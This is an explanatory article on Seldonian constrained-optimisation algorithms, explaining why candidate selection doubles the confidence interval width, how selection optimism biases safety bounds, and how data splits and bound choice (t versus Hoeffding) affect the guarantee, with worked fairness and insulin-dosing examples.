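# Widening confidence intervals as a safety margin against overfitting in constrained optimisation

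## How can an algorithm promise to respect a constraint it can only estimate?

Constrained optimisation means searching for the best solution among those that satisfy some condition. An engineer looking for the lightest bridge that still carries a given load can check the load by calculation. In machine learning, the condition is often harder to check because it concerns how a solution will behave with people or events outside the data. The algorithm can estimate from a sample whether the condition holds, but the estimate may be wrong.

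Statisticians express uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around an estimate that contains the true value with a stated probability. Some learning algorithms use confidence intervals to decide whether a solution is acceptable. While searching for a solution, they make the interval wider than statistically necessary, often exactly twice as wide. The extra width is a safety margin against overfitting, which here means choosing a solution that looks good only because of chance features of the data.

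*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known family of such algorithms, called Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In one of its examples, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. The data came from 43,303 students in Brazil and included nine entrance exam scores and the average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Ordinary linear regression predicted women's grades too low and men's too high, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.28 grade points. A neural network and a random forest did about as badly, with a difference of 0.27.

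The obvious fix is for the algorithm's objective to include a penalty for the gap, but then someone has to choose the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1 the gap hardly moved (0.26), and with a weight of 1.0 it fell to 0.04. A user can't know in advance which weight is enough without analysing the data separately. Thomas and colleagues wanted the user to state only what counts as bad behaviour and how much risk of it is tolerable, and to leave the rest to the algorithm's designer.

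### The requirement

Write θ (theta) for one solution, here one particular rule for turning exam scores into a predicted grade. The constraint value g(θ) is the true expected amount of unwanted behaviour of that solution, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. If the university tolerates a gap of at most 0.05 grade points, then

g(θ) = |average error for women − average error for men| − 0.05,

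where the averages run over the whole population of students and not just those in the records. A predictor with a true gap of 0.28 has g = 0.23 and breaks the constraint. One with a true gap of 0.03 has g = −0.02 and satisfies it. The same form covers very different worries. For an insulin pump, g can measure how much a new dosing rule increases low blood sugar compared with the old rule.

Nobody knows g(θ) for any θ, so an algorithm cannot guarantee g ≤ 0 outright. What the designer can demand is that the algorithm seldom gets it wrong. Let D be the data, a the algorithm and a(D) the solution that it returns from those data. An algorithm is Seldonian if

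Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ (delta) is the largest acceptable probability of returning a solution that breaks the constraint. In the grade example δ was 0.05.

The 95% probability comes from the random draw of the data and does not describe any single predictor, which either satisfies the constraint or does not. Had the university recorded a different set of students, the algorithm would have returned a different predictor. The algorithm meets the requirement if, over a great many fresh datasets, at most about 5% of its runs would return a predictor whose gap is too large. The designer has to ensure this before any user's data arrive.

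### Two ways to bound an average

The algorithm judges a predictor from a sample by computing a high-confidence upper bound on g. For a predictor fixed in advance, this bound lies above g with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the predictor is probably acceptable. The bound is usually the sample average plus an amount called the interval width.

In the grade example the algorithm can pair each woman in the sample with a man and subtract his prediction error from hers. This gives n differences, and their average estimates the true gap. The bound from Student's t distribution, a standard tool of statistics, is

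average + t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread. The multiplier t comes from a table and depends on δ and n. For large samples it is about 1.64 when δ = 0.05 and 1.96 when δ = 0.025.

A gap can be too large in either direction, so Thomas and colleagues bound it once from each side and give each bound half of δ. (This is cautious, because a fixed predictor's true gap can be too large in only one direction, so giving each bound the full δ would be enough.) Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 grade point, and women's errors exceed men's by 0.02 on average. The interval extends 1.96 × 1.0 / 100, or about 0.02, above the measured gap, so the upper bound is 0.04. That is below the limit of 0.05, and the bound in the other direction is lower still, so the predictor passes. If the measured gap were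 0.04, the bound would be 0.06 and the predictor would fail, even though 0.04 is within the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that makes no use of the spread. It needs only the range b, the distance between the smallest and largest values that a difference could possibly take:

average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If predictions and grades both lie between 0 and 4, an error lies between −4 and 4 and the difference of two errors lies between −8 and 8, so b = 16. With the same 10,000 pairs and 0.025 for each side, the width is 16 × √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.22. This is eleven times the width of the t interval and more than four times the tolerance, so even a predictor with a measured gap of zero would fail. Reducing the width to 0.05 would take about 190,000 pairs.

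In return, Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution with that range. The t bound is exact only when the sample average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is only approximately true of real data. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on such an approximation, and they object to relabelling it as fully Seldonian by assuming that the user's data are normal. They also compared how much data the two bounds require, using synthetic data about job applicants and a tolerance of 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a predictor more often than not, compared with around 10,000 with the t bound. Most practical work since then uses the t bound.

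### Searching on one part of the data and testing on the other

Both bounds hold for a solution fixed in advance, but a learning algorithm compares many solutions and picks one based on its score on the data. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in a related setting that choosing the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the risk. This effect, called selection optimism, invalidates any such bound computed on the same data used to choose the solution.

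A Seldonian algorithm first splits the data into candidate data, which it uses to search for a solution, and safety data, which it uses only for a final check. For grade prediction, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the records into the candidate data and 80% into the safety data. A larger safety set narrows the confidence interval in the final check but leaves less data for the search.

Candidate selection comes first. It uses the candidate data to look for a solution that performs well at the main task (here, predicting grades accurately) and is likely to pass the later check. It predicts the outcome of that check by computing much the same upper bound on the candidate data. Designers widen the interval at this stage. The stage provides no guarantee, as Hoag, Kostas and colleagues point out in *Seldonian Toolkit*, which describes software for building such algorithms.

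The safety test then takes the single candidate and recomputes the upper bound on the safety data, with the confidence interval at its normal width. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF), which by convention counts as satisfying the constraint.

The algorithm may refuse because there is too little data for the confidence the user asked for, because the candidate is poor, or because the user asked for something impossible. For example, if men and women differ in average grades, no accurate predictor can give both groups the same average prediction and the same average error, so an algorithm with both constraints should refuse.

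Counting a refusal as a success is reasonable when there is something to fall back on, such as the university's existing admissions process or the dosing rule a doctor already chose. It makes less sense when somebody must act on the algorithm's output and has no default, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not suit those cases. They also observe that an algorithm that always returns NSF is trivially Seldonian, so an algorithm can meet the requirement without being useful.

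δ limits the share of all runs, including refusals, that return a bad solution. Suppose 1,000 universities use the algorithm with δ = 0.05, and 900 of them receive NSF instead of a predictor. Up to 50 runs may still return an unfair predictor, which would be half of the 100 predictors returned. A guarantee that the procedure will rarely return a bad solution therefore doesn't imply that any solution it does return is 95% likely to be good.

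### Why the safety test alone carries the guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for the training of language models, where g is the average harmfulness of a model's responses above some tolerance. The same reasoning applies to grades.

If the candidate data are fixed, candidate selection produces one candidate, θc. The safety data play no part in choosing θc, so relative to those data it is a solution fixed in advance. The safety test computes an upper bound, U, on g(θc).

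Now suppose that the algorithm fails, meaning that g(a(D)) > 0. It cannot have returned NSF, because NSF counts as satisfying the constraint. So it returned θc, and g(θc) > 0. But it returns θc only when U ≤ 0. Both things together put U below g(θc), which means that the upper bound came out lower than the quantity it was supposed to exceed. For a solution fixed in advance, that happens with probability at most δ. In symbols:

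Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θc)) ≤ δ.

The same limit applies for every possible set of candidate data, so it also applies on average over all of them.

In the proof, candidate selection only supplies θc. The guarantee would be the same if the search used gradient descent, a random guess or suggestions from someone who wanted the test to fail. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the UMass Amherst group that developed the method, also concludes that the algorithm is Seldonian however it finds the candidate, as long as it does not use the safety data to find it.

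The theorem is weaker than it may sound, though. Chittepu and colleagues end their proof by stating that the candidate itself satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, but this does not follow. A bad search can propose an unfair predictor every time. The safety test will reject at least 95% of them, which meets the requirement, but every predictor that passes will be unfair.

### What the proof assumes

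The first assumption is that candidate selection uses nothing from the safety data except the number of records, which it needs to predict how wide the final interval will be. A practitioner can easily violate this without realising, by adjusting a setting after receiving NSF and running the algorithm again with the same split. The safety data have then influenced the next candidate, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

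The bounds also need independent samples whose average is an unbiased estimate of the true g. Students in the same small class share a teacher who marks strictly or leniently, so 10,000 pairs from a handful of classes carry less information than 10,000 independent pairs would. For some definitions of fairness, such as the ratio of the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision, no unbiased estimate exists. Thomas and colleagues instead bound each rate separately and combine the two intervals.

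The t bound also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values approach a normal distribution almost regardless of how the values themselves are distributed. The assumption is therefore reasonable for thousands of grades between 0 and 4, but it can be poor for small samples. In simulations in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021), the t bound failed more often than its nominal 5% for uniformly distributed data and for data with a long tail of high values. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) likewise finds that the t bound can be too tight to guarantee its coverage when data are strongly skewed.

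However, *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall* (2025) was motivated by an earlier study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues, in which the plain t interval was remarkably robust at the 95% level and beat two more elaborate methods. That result concerns two-sided intervals, though, where too few errors on one side can offset too many on the other, while a safety test relies only on the upper side.

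Safety problems also tend to have a long tail of high values, since serious harm is usually rare. If a harm occurs in one case in 1,000 and the user tolerates one in 2,000, a safety set of 500 cases will contain no instance of it about 61% of the time. The standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has no width and the t test passes a solution that breaks the constraint. The failure rate is therefore at least about 61%, where the user asked for 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same sample an interval width of about 0.055, and the algorithm would return NSF.

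Finally, the people or events that the solution is applied to after deployment must come from the same distribution as the data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can degrade if users change how they phrase their requests, for instance to evade detection. The grade example has a similar problem because university grades exist only for students who were admitted, while the predictor would be used on all applicants.

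Algorithms can account for some shifts. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues for when the proportions of demographic groups change. If the user knows the new proportions, or at least a range for each, the safety test can compute its upper bound for the new population. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* also lists extensions for environments that change over time and for training data corrupted by an adversary. Each requires knowing or assuming something about how the world will differ from the data.

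### Widening the bound during the search

These assumptions all concern the safety data, the bound computed on them and the world after deployment, not the rule candidate selection uses to decide which solutions look safe enough. A designer can therefore multiply the interval width by any inflation factor k during the search, such as 1 (no widening), 2 or 10, and the probability of returning a solution that breaks the constraint stays at or below δ, as long as the safety test follows and uses its own bound at full width.

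The value of k affects which candidate reaches the test. With the figures used above (10,000 pairs, an interval width of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.05), a predictor passes if its measured gap on the safety data is no more than 0.03. A candidate whose true gap is 0.04 satisfies the constraint but passes only about one time in six. A candidate with a true gap of 0.03 passes about half the time, and one with a true gap of 0.01 passes about 98% of the time. If the margin is too small, the search keeps producing candidates with gaps like 0.04, and the university keeps receiving NSF for predictors that satisfy the constraint. A wider margin pushes the search towards gaps like 0.01, but this usually reduces accuracy, because a predictor that must keep the gap very small has less freedom to fit the grades.

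## Why is the bound too optimistic for the solution the search picks?

For a single solution fixed in advance, a 95% upper bound on g is too low for at most one dataset in 20. Candidate selection instead uses one dataset to compare many solutions. If it compares enough of them, the bound will be too low for some, making them look safer than they are. Because the search keeps only solutions that look safe, it is more likely to pick one of these than if it chose without looking at the data.

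### A hundred candidates at the limit

Suppose the search compares 100 predictors, each with a true g of exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. Suppose also that the candidate data and the safety data are equally large. With δ = 0.05, the interval width is 1.64 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error (s / √n in the t bound). A predictor therefore looks safe if its estimated g is at least 1.64 standard errors below zero.

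Each of the 100 predictors has a 5% chance of looking safe by luck, with an upper bound below zero. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and on average five do. The lowest of the 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors below zero, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Adding the interval width gives an upper bound about 0.9 standard errors below zero for a predictor whose g is 0. In the grade example, where the standard error was 0.01 and the tolerance 0.05, that predictor would have an estimated gap of 0.025, but its true gap is 0.05.

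The safety test then evaluates the chosen predictor on fresh data, where its earlier luck doesn't help. Like any other predictor with g = 0, it has a 5% chance of passing. So the search predicts a pass in 99.4% of runs, but the algorithm returns NSF in about 95% of them. If each g were slightly above zero, these figures would hardly change, but every predictor would break the constraint.

A Seldonian search picks the most accurate predictor among those that look safe, rather than the one with the lowest estimate. This reduces the optimism only a little. If a predictor's accuracy is unrelated to the error in its estimate, the chosen estimate is on average 2.1 standard errors too low instead of 2.5, because every predictor that passed the filter had an estimate at least 1.64 standard errors too low.

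Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and economists call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. It doesn't depend on normal distributions or on independence. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof for choosing the highest of several values, and it works equally well for choosing the lowest g. Let ĝ be the estimate of g, let p be the solution with the lowest estimate, and let q be the solution with the lowest true value. Then

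ĝ(p) − g(p) ≤ ĝ(q) − g(q),

because p has the lower estimate of the two and q has the lower true value. Nobody needs data to determine which solution q is, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side is therefore zero or less on average, which means that the estimate for the chosen solution tends to be too low.

### Similar candidates share their luck

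The 100-candidate example exaggerates the problem because two predictors with nearly the same weights make nearly the same errors for the same students. A sample that happens to make one look fair makes the other look fair too, so the search gains little by choosing between them.

If any two of the 100 estimates have correlation ρ, each estimate's error is the sum of a part that all the predictors share and a part of its own. The search can exploit only the second part, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so the average optimism of the lowest estimate is 2.5 × √(1 − ρ).

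| Correlation between estimates | Average optimism of the lowest estimate, in standard errors | Chance that at least one bound falls below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

At a correlation of 1 the search is in effect looking at a single predictor, and the ordinary 5% returns.

The optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates. The lowest of two independent estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors too low, the lowest of ten is 1.54 too low, and the lowest of ten billion is only about 6.4 too low. Variety among the candidates matters more, so an optimiser that tries 10,000 slight variations on one predictor may produce less optimism than a comparison of 100 predictors that work in quite different ways. It is therefore hard to correct for the number of candidates, since nobody knows how many truly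 different ones there were.

The optimism also shrinks if one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because the search then picks it regardless of the noise. For three options with evenly spaced true values, Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors when the values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported.

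### Conflict between accuracy and the constraint

In Smith and Winkler's examples, the search ranks options by the same quantity it estimates. A Seldonian search instead ranks solutions by accuracy and uses the bound on g only as a filter, so how optimistic the bound is depends heavily on whether more accurate solutions also tend to have a lower g.

The UMass Amherst tutorial says that predicting the safety test with an unwidened interval can work well when the objective and the constraint are aligned, but that the prediction tends to be over-confident when they conflict, probably because of overfitting. The tutorial doubles the interval for this reason. It doesn't explain why conflict makes such a difference, but an example with two predictors shows why.

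When each part of the data in the grade example has 10,000 pairs, the limit on the measured gap is 0.03 in both the search and the safety test. Predictor A has a true gap of 0.04 and predictor B has a true gap of 0.01. As before, A passes 16% of the time and B passes 98% of the time.

Suppose first that B is also the more accurate of the two. The search picks B whenever B looks safe, which happens for 98% of datasets. Because this selection excludes so few datasets, B's estimate is almost unbiased when B is picked. B usually passes the safety test as well, and the algorithm returns a predictor in about 96% of runs.

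Now suppose A is the more accurate predictor. The search picks A whenever it looks safe, which happens only when its measured gap is at least 0.01 below its true value. When it does look safe, its measured gap averages 0.025. The safety test uses fresh data and rejects A in 84% of those runs. Because A looks safe in only 16% of datasets, the algorithm still returns a predictor in about 83% of all runs.

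Adding predictors like A makes the bound more optimistic for the solution the search picks, but only if the search has a reason to prefer them. If there are 20 of them, all more accurate than B and with independent estimates, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%. The search then nearly always picks a predictor that looks safe by chance instead of B, and the algorithm returns something in only 18% of runs. If all 20 were less accurate than B, the search would still pick B, and the algorithm would still return something in about 96% of runs.

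Predictors that break the constraint can pass the filter in the same way, although it takes a larger search. A predictor with a true gap of 0.06 has a 0.13% chance of passing. Among 1,000 such predictors with independent estimates, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes.

Conflict between accuracy and fairness also removes any slack in the constraint. Most real searches adjust a predictor's weights gradually instead of choosing from a list. If increasing accuracy always reduces fairness, the search keeps moving towards accuracy until the predicted upper bound reaches zero. Even if the estimate were unbiased, the bound on fresh data would then be above zero about half the time, and any selection optimism would make this more frequent.

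This kind of conflict is common in fairness problems. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early paper on the Seldonian approach, works through an example in which a company predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The most accurate possible predictor is a straight line, but its average errors for two groups of applicants differ by 0.67, even with unlimited data. The gap arises because the line, as is general in regression, overestimates people of low aptitude and underestimates people of high aptitude, and one group has lower aptitude on average. Closing the gap requires a less accurate line. The paper also describes a risk of penalising unfairness, which pushes the search towards a small measured gap. With little data, the algorithm may return a line whose gap is zero in the sample but large in the population, however heavy the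 penalty.

### Noise and sample size

The size of the optimism in practical units, such as grade points, depends on the standard error. If errors vary twice as much from student to student, the same luck produces twice the optimism. Uneven group sizes also increase the standard error, because the estimate of a gap between groups can be no more precise than the estimate for the smaller group. Splitting 10,000 people into groups of 9,500 and 500 gives a standard error about 2.3 times as large as an even split.

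Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants often used to study fairness. They trained neural networks with an ordinary method and three that penalise differences between men's and women's predictions, then compared the difference in the training data with the difference in new data. With all four methods, the models looked fairer on the training data than on new data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced this discrepancy between training and new data, but others increased it, in certain cases to twice that of the ordinary method. Those models aren't necessarily less fair, since the penalty may have lowered the training figure by more than the discrepancy grew. But the training figure is least trustworthy where a method optimises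 it most strongly, which fits the account of conflict above.

Laakom and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the average discrepancy. The limit rises as the groups become more uneven and as the trained model depends more closely on its particular training records.

More data reduces the size of the optimism but not necessarily how often it occurs. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that in data-driven optimisation generally, the probability of being over-optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows. In the 100-candidate example, four times as much data halves both the standard error and the interval width, so at least one bound still falls below zero in 99.4% of runs. More data helps if the candidates have different true g, because a fixed difference of 0.01 grade points then equals more standard errors.

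The data split can add to the problem. In the tutorial's formula, the average comes from the candidate data, but the width depends on the number of safety records. With the split that Thomas and colleagues used for grades, 20% candidate data and 80% safety data, the estimate is twice as noisy as the width implies. A single predictor with g = 0, chosen without looking at any data, would then look safe 21% of the time instead of 5%. This error would exist even without selection optimism.

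### How hard the optimiser searches

In all these examples the list of candidates exists before the search begins. A real optimiser uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next, which can add further optimism. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) tried to separate these two sources of optimism in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Hyperparameters are the settings a practitioner fixes before training a learning method, and automated tools search for good ones by scoring each configuration on validation data.

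On each of 64 datasets, Schröder and colleagues ran two kinds of search 100 times, with 250 configurations per run. Random search ignores earlier scores when choosing configurations to try, while Bayesian optimisation uses them to propose new ones. With a single validation set of at most 500 records, the configuration that Bayesian optimisation finally chose looked 3.3 percentage points more accurate than it was, on average over 29 datasets with two classes. Averaging over ten splits of the data reduced this overestimate but did not remove it. On one well-known dataset, it fell from 2.2 points to 1.3.

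Part of this optimism comes from taking the best of 250 scores. To isolate the rest, Schröder and colleagues averaged the optimism of every configuration tried at a given step, whether or not the search chose it in the end. For random search, there is no reason for this average to differ from zero at any step. For Bayesian optimisation, it rose as the search went on, and on the same dataset the last configurations scored about 0.8 points too high before any selection among them. The rise was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

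Larger validation sets reduced over-optimism much more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. The final choice of Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as over-optimistic as that of random search with 100 validation records, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found the better models, so using a stronger optimiser isn't a mistake.

The optimism often does no harm in this setting. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed the records of several large tuning studies to check whether each search ended with a worse configuration than one it had already held. Excluding the many runs in which tuning barely improved anything, about 60% did not, while about 10% ended with a worse configuration than the one they started with. Schneider and colleagues explain that tuning uses validation scores only to rank configurations,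 so it doesn't matter if all the scores are too good by the same amount.

A constrained search compares each solution's upper bound with zero, so an error that doesn't change the ranking can still let through a solution that will fail the safety test.

### How far ordinary intervals fall short

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) measures what selection does to confidence intervals, using an experiment in which a charity sent fundraising letters to 50,083 people. Of the 37 versions of the letter, the most successful raised $1.52 per person, with an ordinary 95% interval from $0.83 to $2.20. To test how reliable such an interval is, Andrews and colleagues treated the measured averages as the truth, drew 10,000 new datasets by resampling, and picked the best letter in each.

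Which letter won depended largely on luck, and 31 of the 37 won at least once. The winner's estimate was too high in almost every dataset, typically by $0.61. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 92% of the time, and in almost all of the remaining 8% the whole interval was above the true value. A safety test depends only on errors in that direction, which should occur 2.5% of the time, so the error rate was about three times what it should have been. Coverage was close to 95% for the letters that really were among the best, but only 65% for one weaker letter that occasionally won.

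In their second application, Andrews and colleagues took neighbourhood-level estimates of how well children from poorer families do as adults, and selected the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimates in each of the 50 largest commuting areas in the United States. They then computed an ordinary interval for the average advantage of the selected neighbourhoods. In simulations, the coverage of this interval was close to zero in all 50 areas. Averaging over many neighbourhoods makes the interval very narrow, but the selected estimates tend to be too high, so the interval is centred too high as well. The estimated performance of a model with many adjustable weights can become too optimistic in a similar way, because each weight can fit a little of the noise in the data.

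*Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (Stensrud, 2026) calculates how much coverage is lost when a medical researcher compares two treatments on four outcomes and reports the outcome with the largest estimated effect. The four estimates are independent. Three true effects are zero, and the fourth is above zero by the number of standard errors in the first column.

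| Lead of the largest true effect, in standard errors | How often the ordinary 95% interval misses the true effect | Chance that the researcher selects the outcome with the largest true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all four equal) | 9.6% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 82.3% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 99.3% |

In the first row, too, nearly all the misses are overestimates, so the error rate on that side is almost four times the nominal 2.5%. In the last row, the researcher selects the same outcome in almost every dataset, so selection has practically no effect.

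Stensrud gives a general rule for such cases. If a selection procedure picks the same option from all but a fraction ε of datasets, coverage can differ from its nominal value by at most ε, because the selected interval is that option's interval in every dataset outside that fraction. The rule is cautious. In the fourth row it allows a loss of 4.4 percentage points, while the actual loss is 0.5. It also accounts for the aligned case in the grade example, where the search picked predictor B from 98% of datasets. With 20 more accurate rivals, the search picked a different lucky predictor each time.

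A solution can look safe because its sample average is too favourable, or because the sample understates the spread, s, and so makes the interval too narrow. Stensrud works out the coverage when a researcher tries 16 equally good statistical models and reports the one with the smallest estimated standard error. With 20 patients per treatment group, coverage falls from 95% to 89.1%. With 200 per group it is 93.4%, so this effect becomes minor fairly quickly as the data grow. Stensrud notes that the real loss would usually be smaller, because models fitted to the same data tend to have similar standard errors.

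Rare harms are an exception, because both kinds of luck occur together. If a harm happens not to occur in the sample, the average is too low and the t interval has zero width. A search over many solutions can easily favour one for which this has happened in the candidate data, and widening the interval doesn't help, because doubling a width of zero leaves it at zero.

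## Where did the doubled interval come from, and how is it computed?

The two-stage design is older than the doubling. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used it to improve a policy, a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show each website visitor. The user sets a minimum performance and the largest acceptable risk, δ, of ending up below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to search for a new policy and the rest to test it. Because higher performance is better, the test needs a lower bound instead of an upper one, but otherwise works like the safety test for grades.

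During the search, the algorithm predicts the bound that the later test will compute, using the average and spread from the search data and the number of records in the test data. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues used the predicted interval without widening it, which means the inflation factor k was 1. This worked well with plenty of data, but with little data the search tended to find a policy that was predicted to pass the test easily and then failed it.

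Their remedy was to limit how far the new policy could move from the current one. The search considers only mixtures that give weight α to a candidate policy and 1 − α to the current one. If the current policy chooses an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, every mixture chooses that action between 20% and 70% of the time. A small α limits overfitting, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

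The algorithm picks α by cross-validation. To score each value of α, it divides the search data into up to 20 parts, finds the best mixture on all but one, and scores that mixture on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and chooses the α with the highest average score. In one standard test problem, cross-validation cut the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 recorded runs to 400. But scoring each α takes up to 20 searches, so the team used cross-validation only until the algorithm had found its first improvement.

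### A fixed factor instead of cross-validation

By August 2017 the method had become more general. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* describes an algorithm that accepts any constraint for which the user can supply unbiased estimates. In 2015 the objective and the constraint had both concerned the policy's performance, but now they could conflict, as accuracy and fairness often do. The new algorithm has no cross-validation step and doubles the interval during the search. Thomas and colleagues kept the doubling in their 2019 article.

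Both works give the same practical reason: an algorithm that underestimates the bound during the search will often return NSF. This reason concerns usefulness, not safety. It supports some widening, but doesn't favour a factor of 2 over 1.5 or 3.

The factor also depended on which bound the algorithm used. For Hoeffding's inequality, the 2017 preprint widens the interval by leaving out the 2 under the square root. The search uses b × √(ln(1/δ) / n) and the safety test uses b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), so the search's interval is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide. The 2019 version restores the 2 in the printed formula, so the search no longer widens the Hoeffding interval, although the caption still describes the prediction as conservative.

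The same factor adds a much larger margin to the Hoeffding interval than to the t interval. In the grade example with 10,000 pairs, the standard error was 0.01, the t interval 0.02 and the Hoeffding interval 0.22. Doubling the t interval adds about two standard errors. Widening the Hoeffding interval by a factor of 1.41 adds about nine, and doubling it would add 22. Widening it by a factor of 1.1 would add as much protection against noise as doubling the t interval.

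The 2019 article also contains an algorithm that does not double the interval. For insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues compare a short list of policies that the user supplies in advance. The algorithm tests every policy on all the data and divides δ among the tests, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 99 policies, plus one bound for the current treatment, each bound gets 0.0005. The multiplier t then doubles from 1.64 to 3.29. Doubling an interval at δ = 0.05 therefore has about the same effect as correcting for a hundred comparisons. A search over continuous weights compares far more solutions, though many of them have correlated estimation errors.

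### The formula, part by part

The version that UMass Amherst teaches in its tutorial uses the t bound. Candidate selection looks for the solution that performs best on the candidate data among those that satisfy

average + 2 × t × s / √n ≤ 0,

where the average and the standard deviation s come from the candidate data, and n is the number of records in the safety data. With several constraints, a solution has to satisfy one such inequality for each.

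The search isn't allowed to use the safety records, so it computes both the average and s from the candidate data. A larger sample makes the estimate of s more precise but not systematically larger or smaller, so the value from the candidate data can serve as an estimate of the value in the safety test.

The formula predicts the width of the interval in the safety test. Because an interval narrows as the number of records grows, the formula uses the sample size n of the safety data and the t value that goes with it.

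The factor of 2 multiplies only the interval's width, so the margin shrinks as the amount of data grows, unlike a fixed margin such as tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.03. Suppose again that s is 1.0 grade point and that each side of the gap gets a δ of 0.025.

| Pairs in the safety data | Interval width | Largest measured gap the safety test accepts | Largest measured gap the search accepts with k = 2 |
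|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.01 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With 2,500 pairs, the doubled width alone exceeds the tolerance, so even a predictor with a measured gap of zero counts as unsafe during the search.

### How much of the extra width is a margin?

The candidate average has its own error, which depends on the size of the candidate data. The formula has no term for this error, so the factor of two has to cover both it and selection optimism. The way the designer splits the data therefore affects how much of the margin is left for selection optimism.

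With the 20/80 split in the grade experiment, the candidate average is twice as noisy as the unwidened interval implies. Doubling the interval therefore gives almost exactly the ordinary interval for the candidate data, with no extra width to account for the search.

The table shows how the split changes the effect of doubling when δ = 0.05 and samples are large. The last column is for the 100 independent predictors discussed earlier, each with a g of exactly zero.

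| Candidate / safety data | Doubled interval, relative to the ordinary interval for the candidate data | Chance that one predictor with g = 0 looks safe | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 1.0 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 40% / 60% | 1.6 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 50% / 50% | 2.0 | 0.05% | 5% |

Doubling lowers the last figure from 99.4% to 5% with an equal split, but with a 20/80 split it is still 99.4% after doubling. Two designers who both use k = 2 can therefore have very different protection against overfitting.

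*Variants*, a page documenting an independent implementation of the method, suggests giving each error its own term. Its basic version doubles the Hoeffding interval. The alternative adds the interval for the safety data to the interval for the candidate data:

estimate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × safety records)) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × candidate records)).

If the two parts are equally large, the terms are equal and their sum is exactly the doubled interval. With a 40/60 split the sum is 2.2 times the safety interval, and with a 20/80 split it is 3 times. On this reasoning, two is the right factor for an equal split but too small for the split in the grade experiment. The alternative still ignores how many solutions the search compares, so it serves only one of the doubling's two purposes.

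### When no solution meets the widened bound

The search does not treat the widened bound as an absolute requirement. In UMass' *Candidate Selection*, the part of the tutorial that turns the formula into code, the optimiser is a general-purpose method called Powell, which cannot handle constraints directly. The code therefore builds the constraint into the score that Powell tries to maximise:

- If every widened bound is zero or less, the score is the solution's performance on the candidate data.
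- Otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the sum of the bounds that are above zero.

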